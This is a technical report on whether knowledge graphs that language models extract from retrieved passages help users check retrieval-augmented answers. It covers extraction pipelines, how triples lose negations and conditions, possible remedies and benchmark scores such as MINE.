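# Knowledge graphs extracted by language models as an aid to checking answers based on retrieved text

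## Grounded answers, retrieved text and knowledge graphs

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Web search, customer support and medical question answering all use RAG, partly because users can in principle check an answer against its sources. This requires reading several passages, some of them long and only partly relevant. A knowledge graph, which records facts as entities joined by labelled relations, is more compact. Language models can now produce such a graph from ordinary prose, so a developer can add a step that shows the passages behind an answer as a graph, which the user consults before accepting the answer.

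### From a question to a grounded answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into short passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too, finds the passages with the nearest vectors, and gives them to the language model along with the question. These passages are the retrieved context. A grounded answer is one that the model was instructed to base on this context, whether or not it did so. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes the responses of this standard pipeline as "both grounded and explainable", though the pipeline itself does not guarantee this.

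The method got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks, and passed the best matches to a generator with 400 million parameters. In one version, it estimated the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* by summing over the retrieved passages *z*:

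p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage. The second is the probability that the generator gives to the answer when its input is the question and that passage. This second factor need not vary with the passage. If the generator gives an answer the same probability whatever *z* contains, the retrieval weights drop out because they add up to one after normalization, and the answer comes from the generator alone. Many later systems put all the passages into a single prompt instead of summing over them, but the answer can still be unaffected by what the passages contain.

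A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without retrieved context. Lewis and colleagues saw its effects on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, where their system was right in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied much stronger models. They called a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, and used a language model to sort test questions by this definition. Leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Recall alone does not explain all of these correct answers, because some remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no context. Some answers evidently combine a partial clue in the text with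 something the model learned earlier.

An answer is harder to check when the retrieved text does contain it. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. A model can produce "euro" from its training or by following a retrieved chain of facts from Paris to France to the euro. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when memory and context agree, both routes produce equally plausible text, and nobody can tell from the output which one the model used.

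### Triples, graphs and provenance links

A triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a specification from the body that sets web standards, defines a graph as a set of triples. An entity that occurs in several triples is a single node, so it connects facts from separate sentences.

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, use a made-up news item about a chipmaker, NeoChip, to illustrate how a language model extracts entities and relations from text. Three of the facts in it would look like this as triples:

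- (Quantum Systems, acquired, NeoChip)
- (NeoChip, trades on, NewTech Exchange)
- (NeoChip, specializes in, low-power processors)

A node-link diagram shows each entity as a dot or box and each relation as a labelled arrow. In this example, NeoChip would be in the middle, with arrows connecting it to the few other entities. A provenance link connects a node or an arrow to the sentence it came from, so clicking "acquired" opens the sentence about the 2016 purchase.

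The link is useful even in a case this small. One of the sample extractions by Edge and colleagues describes Quantum Systems as the owner of NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". The news item gives the year of the purchase and reports the first week of trading, but it doesn't state that Quantum Systems kept the company until then. The researchers call extraction a form of abstractive summarization and warn that the text may not explicitly state the resulting relations. A user who wants to know who owned NeoChip just before its listing would find a definite answer in the graph, although the text only makes that answer likely.

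The term "knowledge graph" became popular after Google announced a product of that name in 2012, and it is still loosely defined. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives a simple definition, a graph whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relationships between them. It also notes doubt about whether this distinguishes a knowledge graph from any other graph database. A stricter definition in the survey adds a schema of permitted classes and relations, and coverage of various subject areas. An extracted graph, meaning the set of triples that a language model produces from given text, often meets only the simple definition. A graph extracted from five passages about one question, for example, has no curator and covers little beyond that question.

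### Four arrangements that look alike on screen

A node-link diagram next to a chatbot's answer could represent at least four things, and a user cannot tell which from its appearance. Each lets a checker learn something different.

| Arrangement | Where the graph comes from | What the model has as input when it answers | What a checker can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of the passages | A language model extracts it from the retrieved passages | The passages, as text | What the passages appear to state about the entities in the answer |
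| GraphRAG | The system holds a graph before the question arrives | Facts from the graph, or summaries of them | Which graph facts the system supplied to the model |
| Graph of the answer | A language model extracts it from the finished answer | Any kind of input, or none beyond the question | What the answer asserts, claim by claim |
| Curated graph | People or institutions maintain it independently of the question | The graph need not be part of it | Whether an outside record agrees with the answer |

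From here on, this report is mainly about the graph of the passages. The answering model works from the text and never receives this graph. If extraction adds a node or relation that the text does not state, the error can therefore mislead the reader but cannot have caused a mistake in the answer. In GraphRAG, the same error enters the model's input and can end up in the answer.

Edge and colleagues, at Microsoft, introduced GraphRAG for questions that a handful of passages cannot answer, such as what the main themes of a whole collection are. Their system extracts a graph from the entire collection, groups closely connected entities into communities, and has a language model summarize each community. When a user asks a question, the model drafts partial answers from these summaries, scores each draft from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, and combines the most helpful ones. A language model judged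 the results more comprehensive and diverse than those of ordinary RAG. The evaluation on these two qualities did not measure how easily a reader can check an answer, and many steps now separate the original sentence from the final text, each of which summarizes or rewrites the material.

Simpler designs are also called GraphRAG. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for food scientists. The system first splits a question into four to six subquestions. For some, it looks up triples in FoodAtlas, a graph that software mined from over 155,000 scientific papers, and supplies them to the model. Others go to a language model that receives no graph facts and answers from parametric knowledge. A last step merges everything into one response, and Lee and colleagues warn that this step may blur the two kinds of information. A sentence in the answer may therefore not be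 based on the graph, even though the graph is part of the input.

A graph of the answer, like those the research interface Graphologue draws, makes a long response easier to survey. It contains no independent evidence, so it shows the answer's false claims as links along with the true ones. Comparing the answer with a curated graph, as KNOWNET does for health questions, adds outside evidence, but of a different kind from the retrieved context. Wikidata, for instance, may confirm a claim that the passages never mention. When a curated graph and an answer disagree, the graph may be wrong, since curated graphs have gaps and obsolete entries.

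### The case for showing a graph

Coscia, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Bundling*, observe that relationships between entities are often hard to find in dense passages and spread across many documents, so reconstructing them by reading is slow and error-prone. A graph shows them together. Each relation also has its own link to a source, so a user can check one, return to the graph and go on to the next.

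A graph's usefulness depends on the question. If one sentence in one passage contains the whole answer, highlighting that sentence would work as well as a graph. A graph is more useful when the answer combines facts from several passages. Coscia and colleagues describe how large graphs turn into "hairballs", in which one prominent organization may have hundreds of lines running to it. A graph of five or ten passages should be much smaller than the ones they have in mind, which cover up to about a thousand documents. To make large graphs readable, they have a language model merge and summarize parts of them. They acknowledge that these summaries can include connections the data do not support, so they link each summary to its triples and documents. Their worked examples, on film reviews and an intelligence-analysis scenario, make the benefit plausible but do not measure whether readers catch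 more errors.

Checking relations one at a time can miss cases where every relation is true but together they do not support the answer. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a text states that Bob's mother was born in New York, which does not establish where Bob was born. To conclude that he was born there too, a reader also needs to know that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A user could check every arrow in a diagram of Bob's family, find each one correct, and still accept an answer that the text does not justify.

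Some specialists nevertheless want such displays. Li, Appleby and Suh (2024), in *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants*, questioned 20 professionals familiar with both knowledge graphs and language models, nine in live interviews and the others only in writing. Eleven wanted visualizations from the graph to justify the model's output. One participant asked for a model that shows users which information comes from the graph and which from "the LLM's own knowledge". Another wanted visible links between the words of a response and the graph's nodes, to avoid mistaking a fabrication for a recorded fact.

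These are the wishes of a particular group. Twelve of the 20 participants worked at the same federally funded research centre, and the questions were about exploring existing knowledge graphs, not graphs that a model has just extracted from a few passages. One data scientist in the study called visualization "a gut check" that "gives us confidence", but experiments are needed to test whether that confidence would be deserved.

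TrustGraph's *Query with Graph RAG*, a page of product documentation, walks through a question about the cause of the Bronze Age Collapse. The interface lists the concepts the system picked out of the question, the graph nodes it explored and the relations it selected, including one that credits Joseph Tainter with the "Systems Collapse Model". Each selected relation links to the text it came from. The vendor says this lets users "audit, verify, and trust" what the AI tells them and see "which facts were used". The links let users compare a relation with its source. However, the list of selected relations shows only what the model received, not which facts it used, because the model may still have answered from parametric knowledge.

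### Three questions for the person checking

*Does the retrieved context support the answer?* Context supports a claim when the context, read in full, justifies it. Support doesn't depend on the text being correct, so an outdated article can fully support an outdated answer. A graph of the passages helps most directly with this question, provided that the user treats it as a guide to the sentences in the passages and remembers that the model may have omitted or added something.

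Lee and colleagues show that a system can fail to retrieve the right material with little visible sign. When someone asks why spinach is good for gout, the system recognizes gout as a disease to look up but fails to recognize spinach as a food, and the only visible sign is a missing row in a table. In a graph of the passages, the corresponding sign would be an entity from the question that has no node, or two entities with no path between them. This sign is ambiguous, since the passages may contain the fact and the extraction may have missed it. No visualization of the retrieved passages can reveal a better document that the search never fetched.

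A model used a piece of context if changing that piece would change the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on that document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe how a model that can already produce the answer writes it first and then cites whichever passage fits, so the citation can be correct but not faithful. A graph of the passages cannot show whether the model used them, because software builds the graph from the text alone, with no record of what the answering model did with that text. To find out, researchers have to alter the context and check whether the answer changes.

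A model can also use text that does not support its answer. Suppose a sentence in a retrieved passage says that France's former currency was the franc, and the model answers that France uses the franc today. Deleting the sentence would change the answer, so the model used it, but the sentence does not support the answer.

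## How passages become a graph, and what is lost

Software that turns passages into a graph usually splits the text, prompts a language model for entities and then for relations, merges different names for the same thing, links the results to their source text, selects what to show and draws the graph. Each step can lose or distort information that a checker needs. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python package that carries out most of these steps, and gives the exact prompts it uses. On the paper's own benchmark, the package's graphs retained about two thirds of the facts tested.

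### From text to triples

Models tend to miss information in long inputs, so software first cuts the text into chunks. The documentation for the *kg-gen* package shows an example with chunks of 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), seven models extracted triples from 17 research papers on children's mental well-being, only three sentences at a time, with the preceding three as context.

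Splitting a text into chunks can separate a statement from the thing it refers to. If one chunk names a drug and a later one begins "It did not help smokers", the model may not know what "it" is. Chen and colleagues instruct the model to replace such expressions with what they refer to. In one paper, it replaced "this association" with a phrase that names both the television viewing of one-year-olds and their cognitive skills at four and a half. They acknowledge that working through a few sentences at a time can still miss links between paragraphs. *SocraticKG* (2026) has the model discard any triple that contains an ambiguous pronoun. This keeps vague nodes out of the graph, but it would also remove the fact about smokers.

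KGGen then makes two calls to the model for each text. In the first, the model lists "key entities", which can be nouns, verbs or adjectives. The prompt does not define "key" or mention the user's question, so the model has no criterion for what matters. The second prompt contains the text and this list, and instructs the model to extract triples whose subjects and objects are entities. Mo and colleagues found that two calls gave more consistent entities than one, but anything missing from the list will probably be missing from the graph.

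The second prompt limits each relation to three words, which leaves room for "reduced" or "may have reduced" but not for "reduced, except in patients taking another drug". Short labels make the arrows easier to read and merge, but a condition is kept only if the model puts it in a longer node name or a separate triple.

Extraction can also add unsupported or irrelevant triples to the graph. *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a document suggests a link between "Protein X" and better results for patients, but the extracted triple is that Protein X cured the patient. An advertisement in the same document produces a second triple, about a 50% discount on Protein X. A third, that AI technology replaces chemotherapy, has no basis in the document.

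Some omissions are harmless because a reader can recover the missing fact from the rest of the graph, though this doesn't work for a dropped exception. The system in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) splits a sentence about the Czech village of Šafov into simpler statements, which place the village in a district, the district in a region and the region in the Czech Republic. The graph has no arrow from the village to the country, but a reader can follow the other three arrows to find that Šafov is in the Czech Republic.

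### Merging, linking and drawing

KGGen combines the graphs from all the chunks without using a language model. It converts everything to lower case and keeps one copy of each entity and each triple. "Polish" and "polish" become the same node, as do two people with the same name. If five passages state a relation, the graph contains a single arrow, just as if one passage had stated it.

The next stage looks for different names with the same meaning:

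1. The model receives the whole list of entities and proposes one group of equivalent names.
2. A second model call, acting as a judge, accepts or rejects the group.
3. If the judge accepts it, KGGen gives the group one label and removes its members from the list.
4. KGGen repeats these steps until a set number of rounds have produced no acceptable group.
5. The model then goes through the remaining names in batches and decides whether any belong to an existing group. The judge checks each addition.

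KGGen does the same for relation labels. Its prompts let the model group names that differ only in tense or number, but also names with "close semantic meanings". Mo and colleagues, for example, think "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" should count as equivalent. Loose grouping helps with one of their aims, a densely connected graph from which other software can learn, but it is riskier for checking answers. In an example in the *kg-gen* documentation, "is associated with" is grouped under "is related to", which loses the statistical meaning that "associated" has in a medical paper. The judge is unlikely to reject this grouping, because its prompt contains the same criteria as the first prompt.

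These prompts also contain only the names, not the sentences they came from. In another example from the documentation, one text states that Linda is Joe's mother. A second states that Andrew is Joseph's father and that Joseph also goes by Joe. After merging, the graph contains a single Joe whose mother is Linda and whose father is Andrew. The merge may well be right, but neither text establishes that the two Joes are the same person.

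Merging too little scatters facts about one thing across the graph, so an answer that the text supports can look unsupported. Firsanova and Khlusova's *AGGILE* describes a tool that does not group names. From the Wikipedia article on pugs, it produced separate nodes for "Pug" and "Pugs" and three for the Old Summer Palace in Beijing. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen still sometimes merges too much and sometimes too little.

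In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) describe TRACE-KG, a system that gives the model descriptions and supporting excerpts to compare, as well as names. The model chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as merging two entities or keeping them apart, and ordinary software checks the format of each action, carries it out and logs it. The researchers say that this does not guarantee correct merges, but it does let someone trace how a merge was made.

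The output shown in the *kg-gen* documentation contains no links to source sentences, so a developer who wants them has to add them. It is safer to have software do this than the model. In *ChronoMedKG* (2026), the model returns each triple with a quotation as evidence, and software attaches the article's identifier, so the model cannot invent one. The model could still misquote the article, but a simple text search would catch that.

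A link to the source text cannot help a user check a triple that the model derived from other triples. *KGCaRe* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to infer new relations. In its example, a guardian needs consent from the parents, and the parents can delegate consent to the Court of Protection. The inferred triple is that the guardian can delegate consent to the court. This does not follow, since the premises give that power only to the parents, and no source sentence states it.

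Most systems then leave something out to keep the graph manageable. AGGILE starts from ten keywords by default, and its graph of the Wikipedia article on mathematics omits the engineering, medicine and natural sciences that the article mentions. *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow* (2026) describes a much larger graph of causes and effects, which a model extracted from 328,839 hospital discharge summaries. About a fifth of the summaries yielded no triple. Of the 1.17 million distinct cause-effect pairs, 96.4% occurred only once, and the researchers kept only the 42,798 that came from at least two summaries. Dropping the rest is a reasonable way to find general patterns in noisy records, but it would be a bad rule for checking a single answer, because an important exception may appear in only one sentence of one passage.

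Smaller graphs can nevertheless produce better answers. *Less is More* (2025) removed 40% of the entities and relations from graphs made by language models, by merging duplicates and filtering out doubtful triples, and this improved all four GraphRAG systems it tested. A developer who tunes extraction for answer quality may therefore remove material that a checker would want to see.

Finally, software places the nodes and draws the arrows. AGGILE colours each node by its number of links. The colour shows how many relations the extraction found for an entity, not how much the entity matters to the question. A drug mentioned in only one sentence will look minor, even if that sentence contains the exception.

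### An invented example

The two passages below are invented, as are the question and the answer.

- *Passage 1:* In a trial of 212 adults, drug A reduced asthma attacks, but not in patients who were also taking drug B.
- *Passage 2:* Older patients often take drug B.

Under KGGen's rules, a model could extract these triples:

- (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks)
- (drug A, tested in, adults)
- (older patients, often take, drug B)

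A user asks whether drug A prevents asthma attacks in older patients. The system answers, "Yes. Drug A reduced asthma attacks in adults, and this includes older patients." In the graph, the user finds one arrow from drug A to asthma attacks and another from drug A to adults, which seem to confirm the answer. The graph also shows drug B, but its only link is to older patients, so it looks like a detail about their other medication.

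The passages don't support this answer. In the trial, drug A did not reduce attacks in patients taking drug B, and many older patients take drug B. Whether an older patient can expect a benefit therefore depends on whether that patient takes drug B. Each triple corresponds to words in the text, but nothing in the graph connects drug B with the effect of drug A.

Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*. Lisinopril is a common first choice for high blood pressure, but doctors should not give it to patients with narrowed arteries to both kidneys, for whom amlodipine is a better option. A conventional graph may record that each drug treats high blood pressure without showing that lisinopril is the usual choice. It may even contain a triple with a warning against lisinopril for patients with this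 kidney condition. Parekh and colleagues point out that the graph still would not show how the warning changes the choice between the two drugs. To show this, the graph has to attach the exception to the relation it limits.

### Why short triples lose information

A more careful model could keep the exception, but only if the format has room for it. Let E(T) be the set of triples that a system extracts from a text T. Suppose that T₁ is the first passage above, and that T₂ is the same passage with "including" in place of "but not". The claim that drug A helped patients who were taking drug B is true according to T₂ and false according to T₁. If the system reduces both passages to (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) and (drug A, tested in, adults), then

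E(T₁) = E(T₂)

and anyone who judges the claim from the graph alone must reach the same verdict in both cases. One of the two verdicts will be wrong. A clearer layout or a more attentive user cannot change this, because the information that separates the texts is no longer there.

Longer labels can keep more detail. Mo and colleagues show that GraphRAG puts whole descriptive sentences on its arrows, and Chen and colleagues let a node contain a long phrase. But long phrases seldom recur word for word, so they rarely connect facts. In the graph that GPT-5.4 first extracted from the child health papers, the largest connected part contained 0.4% of the nodes, and the best of the seven models reached only 15.9%. Chen and colleagues then had the models split long nodes into parts and link them to more general concepts. This raised the figure to 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only to 2.0% for GPT-5.4.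 General terms connect facts from different sentences because they leave out the details specific to each one.

The next table shows how much the source texts of a triple can differ. All the texts are invented, and the first six can all become the same triple.

| What is lost | Text | Graph | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Drug A did not reduce asthma attacks. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) | The drug had no effect |
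| Condition | Drug A reduced asthma attacks in non-smokers. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) | Who benefited |
| Quantity | Drug A reduced asthma attacks by 3%. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) | The effect was small |
| Time | Drug A reduced asthma attacks in the first month only. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) | The effect wore off |
| Hedging | Drug A may have reduced asthma attacks. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) | The researchers were unsure |
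| Disagreement | One trial found that drug A reduced asthma attacks. Another found no effect. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks) | A second trial contradicts the first |
| Separate identity | Inhaled drug A reduced asthma attacks. Drug A tablets caused nausea. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks), (drug A, caused, nausea) | The results concern two different products |
| Links between more than two things | Drug A reduced asthma attacks in adults and hospital stays in children. | (drug A, reduced, asthma attacks), (drug A, reduced, hospital stays), (drug A, tested in, adults), (drug A, tested in, children) | Which result belongs to which group |

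Negation is the most drastic case, since losing one word reverses the meaning. *KGCQual* (2026) cites earlier studies in which open information extraction systems, which extract relations from text without a fixed list of them, mishandled negation in up to 40% of cases. That is the worst figure from those studies, not an average for current language models. A negation can also mislead when the graph keeps it. One arrow in Firsanova and Khlusova's graph about pugs is labelled "has no direct relationship with", and someone who traces paths without reading every label would count it as a connection.

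A single adjective can matter as much as "not". The extraction rules in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) keep "former senator" and "fake gun" as single nodes, because a former senator is not a senator and a fake gun is not a gun. *Data Overdose?* (2025) gives a milder example, in which a triple records that researchers have identified certain subtle biomarkers but not that researchers had previously overlooked them.

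When triples leave out the conditions under which a statement holds, sources can appear to disagree when they do not. Abolhasani and colleagues work with engineering and maintenance documents, where many relations hold only in a particular operating mode or period. If a manual states that a valve is open in one mode and closed in another, triples that omit the modes contradict each other, and a user who sees both might reject a correct answer.

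Relations between more than two things are common in research. Chen and colleagues mention moderation, in which one factor changes the effect of a second on a third, as drug B does in the invented trial. An ordinary arrow in a graph connects only two things, so it can't include the third factor.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to attach qualifiers to relations. Parekh and colleagues extract a fourth element with each triple, a list of conditions under which the relation holds or does not hold:

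(drug A, reduced, asthma attacks, [not in patients taking drug B])

*Wikontic* (2025) prompts the model for qualifiers such as date and place, and TRACE-KG also records uncertainty. Both depend on the model detecting the qualifier. *KGCaRe* uses a separate prompt to look for conditions, exceptions and alternatives, which adds a model call for every text, and the result can still be awkward. In its example output, a rule that someone must get permission from a court if consent is not given becomes a triple with "consent" as its subject, "not given" as its relation and "get permission from court" as its object, which makes little sense as a labelled arrow.

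Qualifiers also have to be matched with the question. A user may ask about a five-year-old when the condition is "in children". Parekh and colleagues use another model call to decide whether the question meets each condition, violates it or provides no information about it, but that call can be wrong too. Screen space is also limited, and if a designer hides qualifiers until the user points at an arrow, users who never do so will still see the misleading graph.

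*Data Overdose?* proposes a context field for each triple, in which the model explains why it extracted the relation. The field can restore a detail such as "previously overlooked", but it is in the model's own words, not a quotation, so the user has more generated text to check.

Another approach makes each finding a node. The invented trial would then have a node called "Finding 1", with arrows to drug A (treatment), asthma attacks (outcome), reduction (effect), 212 adults (participants) and drug B (exception). Since passage 2 links older patients to drug B, the user could follow a path from older patients to the exception. The graph becomes more cluttered, however, because one sentence now takes six nodes, and drug A no longer has a direct arrow to asthma attacks.

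A hypergraph serves the same purpose, using links that can join any number of entities. *Hyper-KGGen* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses such links to capture qualifiers and facts with several participants. According to *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026), they preserve the meaning of facts better than triples, which cannot represent negation or doubt. The same paper also notes a lack of labelled examples for training models to extract them. In a display, a link joining five entities is also harder to draw and read than an arrow.

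Developers can also have a second model filter the triples. Huang and colleagues trained one to judge whether a triple agrees with its document, and it was right more than 90% of the time. They made the false training triples by replacing the object of a true triple with another entity. These examples prepare the model well to spot a wrong object, but none of them is wrong because it lacks a condition. A filter also can't restore a fact that the first model missed, because it only removes triples.

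Provenance links are comparatively easy to add, and they work even when the triple is incomplete. In the invented example, a user who clicks "reduced" sees the whole sentence, including the exception. Checking takes the user's time, though, and the benefit depends on the user opening the link and reading to the end of the sentence. It also depends on the link's precision. Chen and colleagues record the paper and section that a triple came from, which would leave a user with pages to search.

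These links help users check only what is in the graph. A user who suspects that a node or arrow is wrong can click it and find that it is not in the source, but there is nothing to click when the model has left something out. Suppose the exception in passage 1 had its own sentence, "Patients who were also taking drug B did not benefit", and the model extracted nothing from it. The link from "reduced" would then open only the sentence before it, where drug A's benefit appears without the exception. After checking the source, the user would be more confident in the wrong answer.

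If the software stores a source sentence for every triple, it can find the sentences that produced no triple and highlight them in the passages. In this version of the example, it would highlight the sentence with the exception. This needs no further model calls, but it gives users more to read, since many sentences yield no triple for good reasons. Chen and colleagues, for example, would prefer to leave out of the graph a sentence that only explains why a study was worth doing. Users who keep finding such sentences highlighted may stop looking. An interface could first show only the sentences that mention an entity from the question or the answer. In this example, it would also have to include sentences that mention entities linked to those, because the sentence about drug B mentions neither drug A nor older patients.

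Highlighting would not help with passage 1 as originally worded, because the exception is in the same sentence as the main finding. That sentence yielded a triple, so the software would treat it as covered. The user could find the exception only by opening the link from "reduced" or reading the passage.

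## Measured omissions and errors in extracted graphs

Several research groups have measured how much of a text's content ends up in the graph. On short, clean articles, newer models and better methods omit far less than those of 2024. However, an average score is weak evidence of whether a graph contains the facts that a particular answer depends on.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a graph's triples that the text states, so extraction errors lower it. Recall is the share of the text's facts that appear in the graph, so omissions lower it. If a passage states 20 facts and the graph has 12 triples, 10 of them correct, precision is 10/12, or 83%, and recall is 10/20, or 50%.

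Precision is easier to measure, because a person can check each triple against the text. For *SocraticKG*, five annotators checked every triple that a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, extracted from three articles. They found support for 75–86% of the triples, depending on the extraction method.

Measuring recall requires a list of the facts a text states, but people divide the same sentence into facts in different ways. One option is to compare the extracted graph with a reference graph. Huang and colleagues ran seven systems on four text collections that come with reference graphs, using a measure that gives partial credit for similar meaning. On the Re-DocRED collection, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, KGGen had a precision of 84% and a recall of 39%, while RAKG had 31% and 92%. KGGen's graphs would contain few false triples but omit most of the facts, while RAKG's would contain nearly all the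 facts along with many triples that match nothing in the reference.

A triple that matches nothing in the reference graph may still be true. On a different collection, REBEL-Sub, KGGen instead had lower precision (42%) than recall (89%). Much of this difference probably comes from how many facts each reference graph contains, since a correct triple lowers precision if the reference omits that fact. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports unmatched triples separately and does not count them as errors.

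Reference graphs can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a sentence about Muhammed Ikram, a Pakistani footballer in the national team. The reference graph records his citizenship and gives Pakistan as his place of birth, which the sentence does not state. GPT-4 extracted his citizenship and his team, both of which are in the sentence, but a standard scoring script gave its output only 61–72%.

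### The MINE benchmark

Mo and colleagues published MINE (Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges) together with KGGen in 2025. It needs no reference graphs, because it tests a sample of facts:

1. A language model writes 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, on topics from art to psychology.
2. A model picks 15 facts from each article, and the researchers check that the article contains them.
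3. The system under test turns each article into a graph.
4. For each fact, software finds the nodes closest to it in meaning and adds everything within two links of them.
5. A model judges whether this part of the graph is enough to infer the fact.

The score is the share of facts that pass. It is a form of recall, and false triples do not lower it.

With GPT-4o, KGGen scored 66%, so its graphs lacked about five of the 15 facts in an average article. GraphRAG scored 48% with the same model. OpenIE, a 2015 tool that splits sentences by their grammar and uses no large language model, scored 30%.

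Later systems have scored higher. SocraticKG has a model write questions and answers about the text (who, what, when, where, why and how) and then extracts triples from those. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) reports 89% with Qwen2.5 7B, so a high score does not require a large model.

| System | Extraction model | MINE score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE | None | 30% | Mo and colleagues, 2025 |
| GraphRAG | GPT-4o | 48% | Mo and colleagues, 2025 |
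| KGGen | GPT-4o | 66% | Mo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues' prompts | GPT-4o | 83% | Chen and colleagues, 2025, since revised |
| KGGen | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% | *SocraticKG*, January 2026 |
| SocraticKG | Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | *SocraticKG*, January 2026 |
| TRACE-KG | GPT-5 series | 90% | Abolhasani and colleagues, April 2026, since revised |
| PersonalAI 2.0 | Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | *PersonalAI 2.0*, May 2026 |
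| KGGen | GPT-4.1 | 82% | Chepurova and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AutoOntic | GPT-4.1 | 86% | Chepurova and colleagues, November 2026 |

Scores from different groups are only loosely comparable, because each group ran the test differently. Abolhasani and colleagues obtained 56% for OpenIE, nearly double the original figure. OpenIE doesn't use a language model, so the difference must come from the retrieval settings, the judge or the way the two groups ran the tool. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) instead counts a fact as recovered if it matches at least one triple. Its own extraction method recovered about 71% of the facts, roughly five points more than KGGen.

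### Have omissions become rarer?

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they show that stronger models omit less. Abolhasani and colleagues ran TRACE-KG with four models on 25 of the MINE articles. The score rose from 75% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 83% with GPT-4o, 87% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91% with GPT-5.

The extraction method matters at least as much as the model. When *SocraticKG* compared methods using Claude 4 Sonnet, GraphRAG scored 52%, KGGen 69%, a single prompt asking for triples 87%, and SocraticKG 96%. GraphRAG scored between 48% and 60% across the five models in that study, and did best with the weakest. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps a method that discards detail may gain little.

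Higher recall often means a larger graph. With Claude 4 Sonnet, SocraticKG extracted about 148 triples per article, compared with 64 for KGGen. A larger graph can also contain more false triples, even if precision hardly changes. With Qwen2.5 7B, SocraticKG produced about 40 triples per article with 84% precision, and the single prompt produced about 20 with 86% precision. If those figures hold for all the articles, a SocraticKG graph would contain about six unsupported triples and a single-prompt graph fewer than three.

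AutoSchemaKG had the highest MINE score in Abolhasani and colleagues' comparison, at 95%. However, its nodes were often phrases copied from the source, and its triples contained 3.6 times as many words as the articles, so a user could read an article faster than the triples extracted from it.

Most of the remaining errors seem to be distortions of something in the text. Abolhasani and colleagues checked 64 relations from TRACE-KG by hand, half from facts that had passed the MINE test and half from facts that had failed it. They compared each subject, relation and object with its source, 192 elements in all. Of these, 165 were accurate, 15 were too general and eight had a changed meaning, for example because a condition was missing. The other four had no basis in the source, and all of them came from the failed facts. Provenance links can help users catch such distortions.

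### Research papers and technical passages

Triples are harder to extract from research papers than from MINE's articles. Chen and colleagues' study of child health papers was first released in October 2025 and has since been revised with models from 2026. In it, GPT-4.1 rated the extracted triples from 0 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensiveness (whether they cover every distinct fact in the text) and relevance (whether they contain only material from the text).

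| Extraction model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.83 | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.64 | 4.88 | 4.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.88 | 4.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.59 | 4.83 | 4.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4.45 | 4.63 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4o | 4.41 | 4.62 | 4.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.98 | 4.28 | 4.91 |

GPT-5.4 left out less than GPT-4o, in line with the trend on MINE. But the ratings don't measure the share of facts extracted. A 4 means "high quality with only minor issues", and an omission that seems minor to someone rating the whole extraction may be decisive for one answer. The judge also rated only a few sentences at a time, so the scores don't reflect whether related facts are connected, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on comprehensiveness even though its graph was fragmented.

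Chen and colleagues had five experts rate 47 pieces of text and their triples. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same rating as an expert 81% of the time. It differed from the experts on 9% of the comprehensiveness ratings and 33% of the accuracy ratings, so its judgments about omissions appear more reliable than those about errors.

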